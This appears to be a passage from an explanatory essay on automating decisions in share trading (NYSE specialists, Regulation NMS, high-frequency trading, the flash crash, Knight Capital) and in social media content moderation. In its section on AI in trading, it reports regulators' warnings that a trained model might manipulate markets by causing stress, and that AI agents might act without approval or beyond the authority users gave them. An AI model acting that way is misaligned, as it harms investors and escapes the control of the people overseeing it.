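Suppose a pension fund wanted to buy 50,000 shares in a company listed on the NYSE in 2003. It called its brokerage firm, which relayed the order to a floor broker in a booth at the edge of the trading floor. The broker walked to the post of the specialist, the one trader the exchange had assigned to that company's shares. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) describes this system, based on a visit in 2003 and 29 more between 2008 and 2010.

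The specialist held auctions, gathering the brokers' orders and setting one price for all of them. If brokers wanted to buy 60,000 shares at $20 and others would sell only 40,000, he could raise the price until more sellers came forward, or sell 20,000 shares of his own. The exchange required him to keep trading "fair and orderly", which sometimes meant losing money to steady the price.

The specialist also decided how much to tell each broker. When one broker mentioned a large buy order, the specialist replied, "I think it's a little heavy", hinting that many other buyers were waiting and that the broker might do better later. Such hints helped large buyers and sellers find each other without alerting the whole market. The floor broker chose when to approach the specialist, how much of the order to reveal and whether to spread it over the day.

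A computer already matched small orders, of up to about 1,000 shares, alongside the auctions, but specialists routinely froze it. They told Beunza and Millo that they could not complete an auction while prices kept moving. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, included the freezing among its charges when it sued several specialists in 2003. Whatever their motive, specialists kept some real authority over orders that the computer was supposed to match.

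### The alternatives that already worked

Instinet, founded in 1969, let large investors trade with one another through computer terminals. The economist Fischer Black proposed automating the NYSE in 1971, and the Toronto Stock Exchange introduced its Computer Assisted Trading System in 1977. In 1996 an online trading entrepreneur founded Island, one of the first electronic communication networks, which matched customers' orders by computer. Island's program filled the best-priced order first, or the earliest if prices were equal, so nobody could favour one customer over another. London and Paris had closed their trading floors well before the NYSE automated.

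The closest comparison is with Nasdaq, an American market that never had a trading floor. In a review of how US shares trade, the SEC (2010) noted that Nasdaq shares had traded in a highly automated way, at many competing venues, for more than a decade. Shares listed on the NYSE still traded mainly by hand until October 2006. The same technology was available for both, so a lack of capability cannot explain why people still handled small orders in NYSE shares. The comparison is imperfect because Nasdaq had no floor traders to resist the change, and because regulators had intervened there, introducing new rules on handling customers' orders in 1996 and acting against dealers for anti-competitive behaviour.

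Large orders were harder to automate. If a pension fund displayed an order for 50,000 shares on a screen, other traders could buy first and push up the price. A specialist whom both sides trusted could prevent this, but early electronic networks could not. Only a few years before the floor declined, investment firms began to use programs that split a large order into many small ones, and banks opened "dark pools", electronic venues that hide orders until they have traded. The capability explanation therefore fits large orders much better than small ones, which computers had been able to match for decades.

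### Why the floor lasted

Members of the NYSE owned "seats", which gave them the right to trade on the floor and a say in how the exchange was run. A member who voted for automation might be voting to end his own job. Investors, who bore most of the cost of slow trading, had no vote.

Specialists had the most to lose, because they traded for their own accounts while seeing orders that other traders could not. In its 2003 lawsuit, the SEC accused some of them of trading ahead of their customers and of stepping between buyers and sellers who could have dealt directly. Specialist firms agreed to pay $240 million in a settlement with the exchange, although Beunza and Millo report that a judge later reversed the convictions of leading specialists. The floor was also good publicity for the exchange, with 55 international television networks broadcasting from it by 2003.

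Customers also had their own reason to stay with the NYSE, because buyers go where the sellers are and a faster market with few orders is of little use to them. Having the most orders helped the exchange keep more than 80 per cent of trading in its listed shares in 2003, and would have slowed any rival even if regulators had not helped the exchange.

The floor also benefited from a rule that American exchanges had drafted decades earlier. They had agreed to avoid "trade-throughs", in which one market fills an order at a worse price than another market is displaying. The rule did not distinguish between a price that a computer could honour at once and one that a person had to confirm.

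### Regulation NMS and a single order

Suppose that in 2004 an investor sent an order to buy 100 shares to an electronic market, where the lowest offer was $20.01. On the NYSE floor, a specialist was offering the same shares at $20.00. The electronic market was supposed to match the specialist's price or pass the order to New York. An automated market took one second to respond, but a manual one often took 15, and by then the $20.00 offer might be gone. The delay could cost the investor more than the one dollar he stood to save.

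The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) changed this by protecting only prices that traders could reach immediately and automatically. The electronic market could now fill the order at $20.01 despite the specialist's manual price of $20.00, unless the NYSE's computers could fill it at $20.00. The Order Protection Rule (Rule 611) also covered Nasdaq shares, which the exchanges' old agreement had not.

Beunza and Millo conclude that the NYSE automated "out of legal imperative", not because matching software had become fast and cheap. This slightly overstates what the SEC's rule required. An exchange could still quote prices by hand, but its rivals could then take its customers without waiting for a reply. The rule in effect increased the competitive pressure on the floor, and the NYSE's managers decided how to respond. However, they could not promise automatic prices and let specialists withdraw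 them at will. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Issues Regulation NMS Adopting Release*, an exchange that combined the two methods had to define in advance when its prices could switch from automatic to manual.

It is uncertain how much the old rule protected the floor. SEC staff estimated that about one trade in 40 took place at a worse price than the best one on display, with similar rates for NYSE shares, which the rule covered, and Nasdaq shares, which it did not. An exchange that lost a trade this way could only complain afterwards. But traders had more reason to bypass the slow prices on the NYSE, and might have done so more often without the rule.

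### The Hybrid Market

The NYSE's owners changed before its trading system did. John Thain, a supporter of new technology who became chief executive in 2004, arranged a merger with Archipelago, an electronic exchange, and bought out the members' seats. Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC* reported that people cited the SEC's decision as one reason for the Archipelago bid. In March 2006, floor traders booed Thain at the close of trading. After the deal closed that year, the NYSE was a company with outside shareholders and no longer needed its floor traders' consent.

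The Hybrid Market, introduced from October 2006, removed the size limit on automatic trading. Customers could choose between a computer that matched orders continuously and a specialist who held auctions alongside it. If a share price moved beyond a set threshold, the system slowed down and returned to a manual auction. Specialists also kept the opening and closing auctions, which brought in as much as 70 per cent of their income and took place outside the hours when Regulation NMS required an instant response.

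Running floor auctions alongside automatic execution worked badly. By the time a specialist had gathered orders for an auction, the computer had often filled them or they had gone to another market. "The order walks away from you," one specialist told Beunza and Millo. The exchange's computer took 360 milliseconds to process an order, while its rivals took about ten. Specialists' and floor brokers' share of trading fell from nearly 20 per cent in 2006 to about half that in 2007, and one firm handed back its specialist's licence because it thought nobody would buy it.

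In November 2008 the exchange adopted a new design that people from the floor had helped develop. Specialists became "designated market makers", who traded by algorithm during the day and held auctions only at set times or in unusual conditions.

| Decision | Specialist before October 2006 | Designated market maker from November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching orders during the day | Held auctions, while a computer matched small orders | Had no part, because a computer matched all ordinary orders |
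| Setting opening and closing prices | Held an auction | Held an auction |
| Interrupting automatic trading | Could freeze the computer | Held an auction when the price crossed a set threshold |
| Trading for his own account | Judged each trade | Used an algorithm |
| Seeing orders before other traders | Could do so | Gave this up |

The new design gave people a clearer role than the Hybrid Market had, but it did not return everyday trading to them. The exchange also began to subsidise the market makers, which suggests their remaining work did not pay enough to keep them there.

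### What happened to speed, volume and prices

The SEC's 2010 review gives these figures for shares listed on the NYSE.

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Average time for the NYSE to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
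| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The NYSE lost most of its market share after it automated. Once it executed trades by computer, as its rivals did, customers had less reason to prefer it, and several rivals were faster and cheaper. But the total market nearly tripled, so the NYSE's own trading seems to have fallen only from roughly 1.7 billion to 1.5 billion shares a day, based on its share of each year's average volume. The SEC cautioned that its figures did not show whether investors were better or worse off.

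In *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, Hendershott and Moulton (2011) studied trading costs and prices around the introduction of the Hybrid Market. The time to execute a market order, which buys or sells at the best price available, fell from ten seconds to less than one. Prices became more efficient, meaning they contained less random noise. But the bid-ask spread widened. This is the gap between the price at which a trader can sell immediately and the higher price at which he can buy.

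They attribute the wider spread to adverse selection, the risk of trading with someone who knows more. Suppose a dealer offers to buy shares at $19.98 and sell them at $20.02, and good news makes the shares worth $20.10. A trader who hears the news first can buy at $20.02 and cost the dealer eight cents a share. A dealer with ten seconds to reconsider may raise his price in time, but if the trade takes less than a second, he will lose more often. He may then widen his prices to $19.97 and $20.03 to compensate. A saver who buys 100 shares would pay a dollar more as a result, even though the better-informed trader has helped bring the price up to date.

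Beunza and Millo cite a study by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) which found that an earlier step in automation at the NYSE narrowed spreads. In 2003, computers began to update displayed prices while specialists still ran the auctions. The results may differ because specialists kept their authority in 2003 but lost much of it in 2006. However, the Hybrid Market also made trading much faster, so its wider spreads are not clear evidence that human judgment had kept costs down.

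### Whether the floor would have closed anyway

Catherine Kinney, president of the NYSE in the mid-2000s, believed the exchange would have automated even without Regulation NMS. In a 2009 interview quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, she said officials already knew the specialist system could not handle the volume the exchange needed to compete with automated markets. She said the exchange had begun to automate "because we were going to have to go there".

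The growth in trading supports her. Over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, 2.9 million trades come to about 124 a second across all markets, and 22.1 million to about 944. No practical number of specialists could have judged each of those trades. However, much of this growth probably resulted from automation, so a market that had stayed manual might never have had to handle 944 trades a second. Programs were dividing large orders into small ones, which helps to explain why the average trade shrank by almost two-thirds. Fast automatic markets also attracted firms that traded far more often than people could.

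Customers' demand for speed is stronger evidence for Kinney's view. According to the SEC Historical Society, the average NYSE trade took two minutes in 1984 and 14 seconds in 2005, so the floor had been getting faster for two decades before the new rule took effect. Its electronic competitors needed a second or less. The closure of the London and Paris floors also shows that exchanges could abandon manual trading without an American rule. The SEC described new technology as "a primary driver and enabler" of the change in share trading, and called Regulation NMS an important impetus for the NYSE's move in 2006.

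The witnesses on both sides had reasons to favour their own accounts. Kinney was explaining, in hindsight, a change she had helped to manage. Many of the people Beunza and Millo interviewed worked on the floor and thought the SEC was hostile to it. The SEC was also responding to technology when it wrote the rule, since it objected that the old one had been designed "for a world of floor-based markets". Cheaper computing would probably have ended most manual trading at the NYSE eventually, and Regulation NMS is probably a large part of the reason it ended in 2006. The NYSE still had 79.1 per cent of the trading in the shares it listed in January 2005, so customers were not yet leaving fast enough to force it to automate.

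Other changes make it hard to measure the rule's effect more precisely. Richard Grasso, the NYSE's chairman and a strong defender of the specialists, resigned in September 2003 after an outcry over his pay. His successors favoured technology, and by 2006 the members no longer owned the exchange. If the SEC had kept the old rule, Grasso's successors might still have automated trading, though they could have taken longer and left the specialists with more authority.

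### The proposal to remove the rule

On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the Order Protection Rule. WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) sets out the agency's reasons. The number of exchanges trading US shares has grown from about eight in 2005 to 17, and a broker must in practice connect to each one, however small, in case it displays the best price. The SEC estimates that connecting to all of them costs a broker about $5.7 million a year in data and connection fees. It also argues that the rule can expose a large investor's plans by forcing its broker to trade with small orders on distant exchanges, and that modern software can find good prices without the rule.

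Repeal would give more discretion to brokers and the software that chooses where to send their orders, and none of these reasons for it involves bringing back the trading floor. A broker could disconnect from a small exchange, and its customers could then miss a better price there. The SEC estimates that a broker would save about $307,000 a year for each exchange it dropped (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). The broker would keep that saving unless competition forced it to lower its charges, while its customers would pay any higher price for their shares.

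If the SEC repealed the rule, brokers would still have a duty of "best execution", which requires them to seek favourable terms for their customers. The SEC considers this sufficient. It does not expect the average small investor's prices to change much, though it accepts that some orders could get worse prices. Critics at two SEC meetings before the proposal doubted that anyone could enforce the duty. The trading firm Citadel Securities, the campaign group Better Markets and five senators separately asked the SEC to keep the rule.

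The SEC cites today's close connections between markets as evidence that the Order Protection Rule is no longer necessary, but Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) points out that those connections developed partly because the rule encouraged them. Exchanges would very likely remain automatic after repeal, which would show that they no longer need the rule as an incentive, but not that the NYSE needed no incentive in 2005. Since then, the exchange has built its business around automatic trading, and the specialist firms have laid off many of the people who could do the work by hand.

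The rule remains in force. The SEC took comments on its proposal to remove the rule until August 17 and received about 1,200. Gayed reports that Jamie Selway, the SEC's director of trading and markets, said in October that a decision would very likely come in the first quarter of 2027. According to Mondaq's *The SEC's One-Commissioner Quorum Rule Raises A Larger Question* (2026), resignations and vacancies have left only two of the five commissioners in office. One is the chairman, Paul Atkins, who voted against the rule in 2005. The other, Mark Uyeda, called the proposal "an important beginning" in his *Statement On The Proposed Amendments To Regulation NMS* (2026).

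## High-frequency trading: speed competition and its brakes

Once exchanges matched orders by computer, trading firms could profit by having faster computers than their rivals. High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second. They make money partly by quoting prices at which others can trade, as the NYSE's specialists once did, and partly by reacting first when a price changes.

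### One stale quote

Suppose a dealer on one exchange offers 400 shares at £10.00 each. A burst of buying on a second exchange then pushes the highest bid there up to £10.005. The dealer's offer is now out of date, or "stale", so anyone who buys his shares and sells them on the second exchange makes £2. The dealer sends a message cancelling his offer, and several trading firms send messages accepting it. The first exchange's computer processes these messages one at a time. If it reaches the dealer's first, he loses nothing; otherwise, the firm whose message it reaches first makes the £2 and the others get nothing.

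Traders call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay in sending and processing a message. The winner doesn't need secret information, because everyone can see the price change on the second exchange.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races with nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, the messages include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so the researchers could see who had lost. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimate that latency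 arbitrage yields about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

### Why no person can approve the trade

A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to press a button after seeing a light. That is at least 20,000 times as long as the usual winning margin, so a firm that required a trader's approval would lose every race against an automated rival. The shares would be gone before the trader had finished reading the price. The firm could afford her time, since at £30 an hour a ten-second decision would cost about 8p, far less than the £2 at stake.

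Dealers also need automation for defence. Even a dealer who never picks off others' stale quotes has to cancel his own before a program trades against them, and he cannot do that by hand.

Slower firms can still stay in the market. Suppose six equally fast firms compete, and one of them posts a quote that becomes stale by £2. It has a one in six chance of cancelling in time, so it loses £1.67 on average. It also gives up the 33p it could expect to make by racing to take another firm's stale quote, so the full cost of quoting is £2. A slow firm always loses the £2 but gives up no chance of winning a race, so it can quote the same prices. In the London data, Aquilina and colleagues found that the six firms most active in races won 82 per cent of them, while firms outside that group had posted about 58 per cent of the quotes that racers took. Both fast and slow firms recover these losses from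 investors through a wider bid-ask spread.

People at trading firms still decide which strategies to run, how much money to risk and when to switch a program off.

### Faster machines and the same prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that competition in latency arbitrage mainly reduced the time available to trade, whereas competition normally reduces the profit from an easy trade. They studied two investments that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one moved before the other, a trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit per unit traded barely changed. They estimated that arbitrage between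 these two investments was worth about $75 million a year.

Firms have paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables and space on the rooftops of exchanges to trade faster than their rivals. If every firm becomes faster by the same amount, each wins as often as before but has spent more. As with the two couriers that both dropped review, no firm can safely stop spending on speed unless the others do too.

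Budish and colleagues attribute this race to the way exchanges process orders. Exchanges treat time as continuous and handle messages one by one, so one message must come first even when every firm sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment. The practice dates from the era of human trading, when nobody could measure arrival order to the microsecond. Aquilina and colleagues found that, even with electronic trading, the winning message in about 4 per cent of races had reached the exchange slightly after the first losing one, because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

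Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions instead. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trade them all at a single price. In the earlier example, the dealer would normally have time to cancel his stale offer of £10.00. If he failed to, the trading firms would have to outbid one another for his shares, which would push the price towards £10.005 and give the dealer most of the £2. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds, or one ten-thousandth, of the interval.

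The batch auction proposal weakens a purely technological explanation of automated trading. Fast computers let traders react within microseconds, but an exchange's rules determine how much that speed is worth. Exchanges also sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own, so they have a commercial reason to preserve the value of speed. Batch auctions would still leave individual trades to programs, because people cannot assess a trade in a tenth of a second, but the programs would have time to make more checks without losing to a rival that made none.

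### What investors gain from automation

The main argument for automated market-making is that it has made trading cheaper. A program can track thousands of shares and update its price for each one as conditions change. It is therefore less likely than a person to leave a stale quote on display, so it can quote a narrower spread. It also saves the wages of the dealers it replaces.

Aquilina and colleagues criticise the speed race but accept that the move from human to electronic trading has reduced trading costs overall. In their data, an investor paid just over £3 through the spread on a £10,000 trade. Market rules that eliminated latency arbitrage would save the investor about 17 per cent of that, or roughly 50p, and a return to human dealers might well add more than that to the cost of the trade.

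Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. The savings are therefore good evidence of the benefits of automating trades, but much weaker evidence of the benefits of the later spending on speed. Average costs also don't show what happens on the rare days when automated markets fail.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

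On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated and published the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program with a sales target of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next would be 4,500. If volume doubled, so would the target, even if no more investors wanted to buy.

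That weakness mattered because high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report, which called this a "hot potato" effect. In 14 seconds, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The seller's program was responding to volume that reflected very little new demand.

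The mutual fund company had sold as many contracts in a single day before. That time it traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000. On May 6 it sold that many in about 20 minutes. The slower method was still available, so technology did not determine the company's choice.

*The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every account that traded the E-mini on May 6 and the three days before. High-frequency traders normally held small positions and soon sold what they bought, and the study found that they did not significantly change this pattern while the price fell. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale. They also had no obligation to try, because the E-mini market imposes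 no duties on market makers. A 2014 version of the study concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

The E-mini stopped falling after an automatic pause in trading. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and the exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each trading day. The price soon began to recover.

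Prices of many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after extreme price moves so that staff could assess the situation. SEC and CFTC staff found that some firms then went back to trading by hand, but had to focus on a limited number of shares because they could not keep up with the volume. Others withdrew altogether. With few real buyers left, computers matched sell orders with "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expected to trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-mini trading had resumed.

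People regained authority for part of that afternoon, and many chose to stop trading. That was sensible for a firm that did not know whether its data were correct, but it left investors' automatic sell orders with almost no buyers. Human judgment was of limited use because people could follow only a few of the thousands of shares their programs normally quoted prices for.

The NYSE also had a brake. CME Group points out that the NYSE slowed trading in several shares, including Accenture's, but that their prices kept falling as orders went to other markets. CME had an interest in making its own pause look better than the NYSE's, but the rerouting is what one would expect under Regulation NMS, which let other markets ignore prices that were not available automatically. CME could stop E-mini trading completely because all of it took place on one exchange.

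More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. Exchanges later cancelled trades that were more than 60 per cent away from those levels. An investor whose shares had sold for 55 per cent less than their 2:40 p.m. price had to bear the loss, even if the price recovered within minutes.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a brokerage and trading firm, handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 it prepared for a new NYSE programme for small investors' orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

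Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician failed to copy the router's new software to one of its eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not retest Power Peg.

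When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server received the signal and began sending orders without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, almost 1,500 a second on average. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

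People at Knight could have intervened. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw the positions growing soon after trading began, but the screen they used did not show the firm's limits, raised no alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

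Throughout those 45 minutes, Knight's staff had the formal authority to disconnect the router. They did not clearly understand what it was doing and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it, so real authority stayed with the faulty program.

Incentives alone don't easily explain the accident. Knight bore most of the direct loss, although its trades also moved prices for other investors, helping some and hurting others. With so much to lose, the firm should have wanted strong limits on its software. The technology was also available, since Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. Managers most likely underestimated the risk. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a system traded on test data, and it fixed that fault without reviewing its other controls.

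Competition may also have contributed. The SEC approved the NYSE programme on July 3, 2012, which left firms about four weeks to prepare for its launch. The SEC's order against Knight does not establish that the firm skipped checks to meet that date, and a second technician could have reviewed the eight servers without much delay.

### Limits, pauses and kill switches

In June 2010, after the flash crash, US exchanges began pausing trading across all markets for five minutes in any covered share whose price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. The pauses applied at first to shares in the S&P 500. Traders could no longer avoid a pause by using another exchange, as they could with the NYSE's own brake.

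Some brokers used to let fast customers send orders straight to exchanges without checking the orders first. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Because the rule applies to every broker, none can gain speed by skipping the checks.

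The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but the review had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty on Knight. This was its first enforcement action under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had lost, so it probably added little to the firm's incentive to avoid another error. But it showed other brokers that the SEC would examine whether their limits worked.

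A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one.

| Brake | What people decide beforehand | What stops the trading | What people can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The largest acceptable order or total exposure | The broker's software | Correct the fault or change the limit |
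| E-mini pause | How far the price may move | The exchange's software | Change their orders, within five seconds |
| Single-share pause | The price move that triggers it | The exchanges' software | Reconsider their orders for five minutes |
| Kill switch | Who may use it, and when | A person, or software at a preset limit | Decide when to reconnect |

Most of these brakes leave the decision to stop with another machine, because a person would notice the problem too late. A capital limit linked to Knight's router could have blocked its orders soon after the market opened, without a manager reviewing each one.

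Brakes give people some authority, because people set the limits in advance and can use a longer pause to decide whether to continue trading. In five minutes, a trader can telephone a colleague or check whether a price is real. The five-second pause in the E-mini left time for little more than changing an order, and programs probably placed many of the orders that restarted trading. The pause seems to have worked mainly by giving buyers, human or automated, time to arrive.

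Batch auctions would act as a very short brake at all times. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that the auctions would make small flash crashes less likely, partly because dealers would offer to trade more shares if stale quotes posed less risk. They also noted that continuous markets are implicitly designed as if computers were infinitely fast. However, a batch auction every tenth of a second would not by itself have stopped the mutual fund company's program from selling 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes.

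### Artificial intelligence in trading

The programs behind both accidents followed fixed instructions. In newer systems that learn from data, people set an aim, such as profit within a risk limit, and the system may find a strategy that nobody wrote down. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and sell at the same time. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, without its managers intending this.

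Existing brakes would catch some of these problems. The Market Access Rule applies to a broker's orders whether a person, a fixed program or a trained model produces them. But a capital limit is designed to stop a firm from taking on too much risk, and a model could manipulate prices profitably without exceeding that limit. Limits on each firm also do little to stop many firms from selling at once, so market-wide trading pauses remain important.

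American regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software to deal with customers, though it was not mainly about automated trading. In December 2025 FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warned that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them. It suggested firms consider where a person should oversee an agent's work. For trades that depend on microseconds, that oversight has to come before the market opens, when staff can test a model, approve changes to it and set its limits.

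## Content moderation on social media platforms

Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules or the law, and what to do about them. A platform can remove a post, show it to fewer people, cover it with a warning or suspend the author's account. Like trading firms, the largest platforms face far more decisions than people can make one at a time. But when a platform wrongly removes a post, it usually loses nothing and the harm falls on the person who wrote it, whereas Knight Capital paid for most of the damage its faulty router did.

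### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a photograph, the platform's software first checks whether it matches a known illegal image, using a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) traces the method to YouTube's copyright system of 2007 and to PhotoDNA, which Microsoft helped develop in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse. When an upload matches an image of that kind, platforms are likely to remove it at once and may suspend the account. No one needs to review the new copy because a person has already judged the image.

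If nothing matches, classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples, score how likely the post is to break particular rules. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, for example, and a separate system then determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. Agrawal and colleagues' distinction between prediction and judgment fits this design well. The model supplies the prediction, and whoever sets the second system's rules has judged how bad each kind of mistake would be.

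The main rule is the confidence threshold, the score above which the software removes a post immediately, without human review. Posts that score somewhat lower go to a queue for human reviewers, and those with very low scores stay up.

Software also sets the order in which reviewers see posts. Meta found that its reviewers often spent too much time on minor or harmless posts, so it now puts the potentially most harmful ones first. A post near the back of the queue may stay up for a long time before anyone looks at it. Meta's software also settles some user reports by itself, so a person may never see a reported post. If a platform removes a post, its author can usually appeal, and a person or another program reviews the appeal, depending on the platform and the country.

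### Moving the threshold

A hypothetical classifier scores 6,000 posts a day at 0.60 or higher for harassment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harassment makes up 970 of the 1,000 posts that score 0.95 or more, 1,700 of the 2,000 between 0.80 and 0.95, and 2,100 of the 3,000 between 0.60 and 0.80. The platform removes every post above its threshold and sends the rest of the 6,000 to reviewers.

| Threshold | Automatic removals | Mistaken automatic removals | Posts sent to reviewers |
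|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 30 | 5,000 |
| 0.80 | 3,000 | 330 | 3,000 |
| 0.60 | 6,000 | 1,230 | 0 |

The classifier is the same in every row. A manager could give it authority over six times as many posts by lowering one number from 0.95 to 0.60, but the share of its removals that are mistaken would rise from 3 per cent to about 20 per cent.

Precision is the share of removals that are correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches. Lowering the threshold for removal raises recall and usually reduces precision. Kayyali warns that a platform can call a classifier "99% accurate" without explaining which measure it means. For example, if 6,000 posts in a million are harassment, a program that never removes anything is 99.4% accurate.

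Averages can also hide large differences between groups of users. Kayyali cites Facebook documents leaked in 2020, according to which the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time.

### The cost of reading everything

People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If that means at least 200 billion, people would have had to check about 2.2 billion pieces a day to review everything. At ten seconds each, this would take some 770,000 reviewers working eight hours every day. Meta has thousands of reviewers, according to its *How review teams work* (2024).

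At $10 an hour, that workforce would cost about $22 billion a year, more than a third of Meta's 2024 profit. Meta removed less than 1 per cent of the content, so at least 99 reviews in 100 would have changed nothing. Universal human review is therefore possible but too expensive for any platform to choose, whereas human approval of a trade is impossible when rivals act within microseconds. Software avoids most of the expense of review because a platform can spread the software's fixed costs over billions of decisions.

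Platforms need software to sort posts because there are so many, but the volume doesn't determine the threshold for removal. A platform that cannot afford to have people review 5,000 doubtful posts can remove them all, leave them all up, or wait until somebody complains.

### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020 YouTube sent its reviewers home because of the pandemic. The Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020) explains that most could not moderate from home because doing so would have put users' data at greater risk. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* quotes YouTube's statement that it had to choose between "potential under-enforcement or potential over-enforcement". YouTube chose over-enforcement and let its software remove more videos.

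| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored | 41,000 | About 160,000 |

The figures for removals come from TheWrap, those for appeals from Tubefilter (2020), and those for restored videos from the Hungarian government. The government's page gives only 116,000 appeals for the first quarter, but Tubefilter's figure fits better with other reports that appeals nearly doubled.

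Creators appealed against about 3 per cent of removals in both quarters. Restored videos equalled about 25 per cent of appeals in the first quarter and 50 per cent in the second, which suggests that the software's extra removals included many more mistakes. Nobody appealed against the other 97 per cent of removals, so the total number of mistakes is unknown. YouTube removed three times as many videos as before in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety. The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reported that the company "accepted a lower level of accuracy" in these areas. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) attributed the record removals to the company's decision to put the community's safety first.

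Facebook also sent reviewers home, but it reported acting on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury that quarter because it had relied on people to review them.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was returning more moderation decisions to people because its software could not match the precision of trained reviewers.

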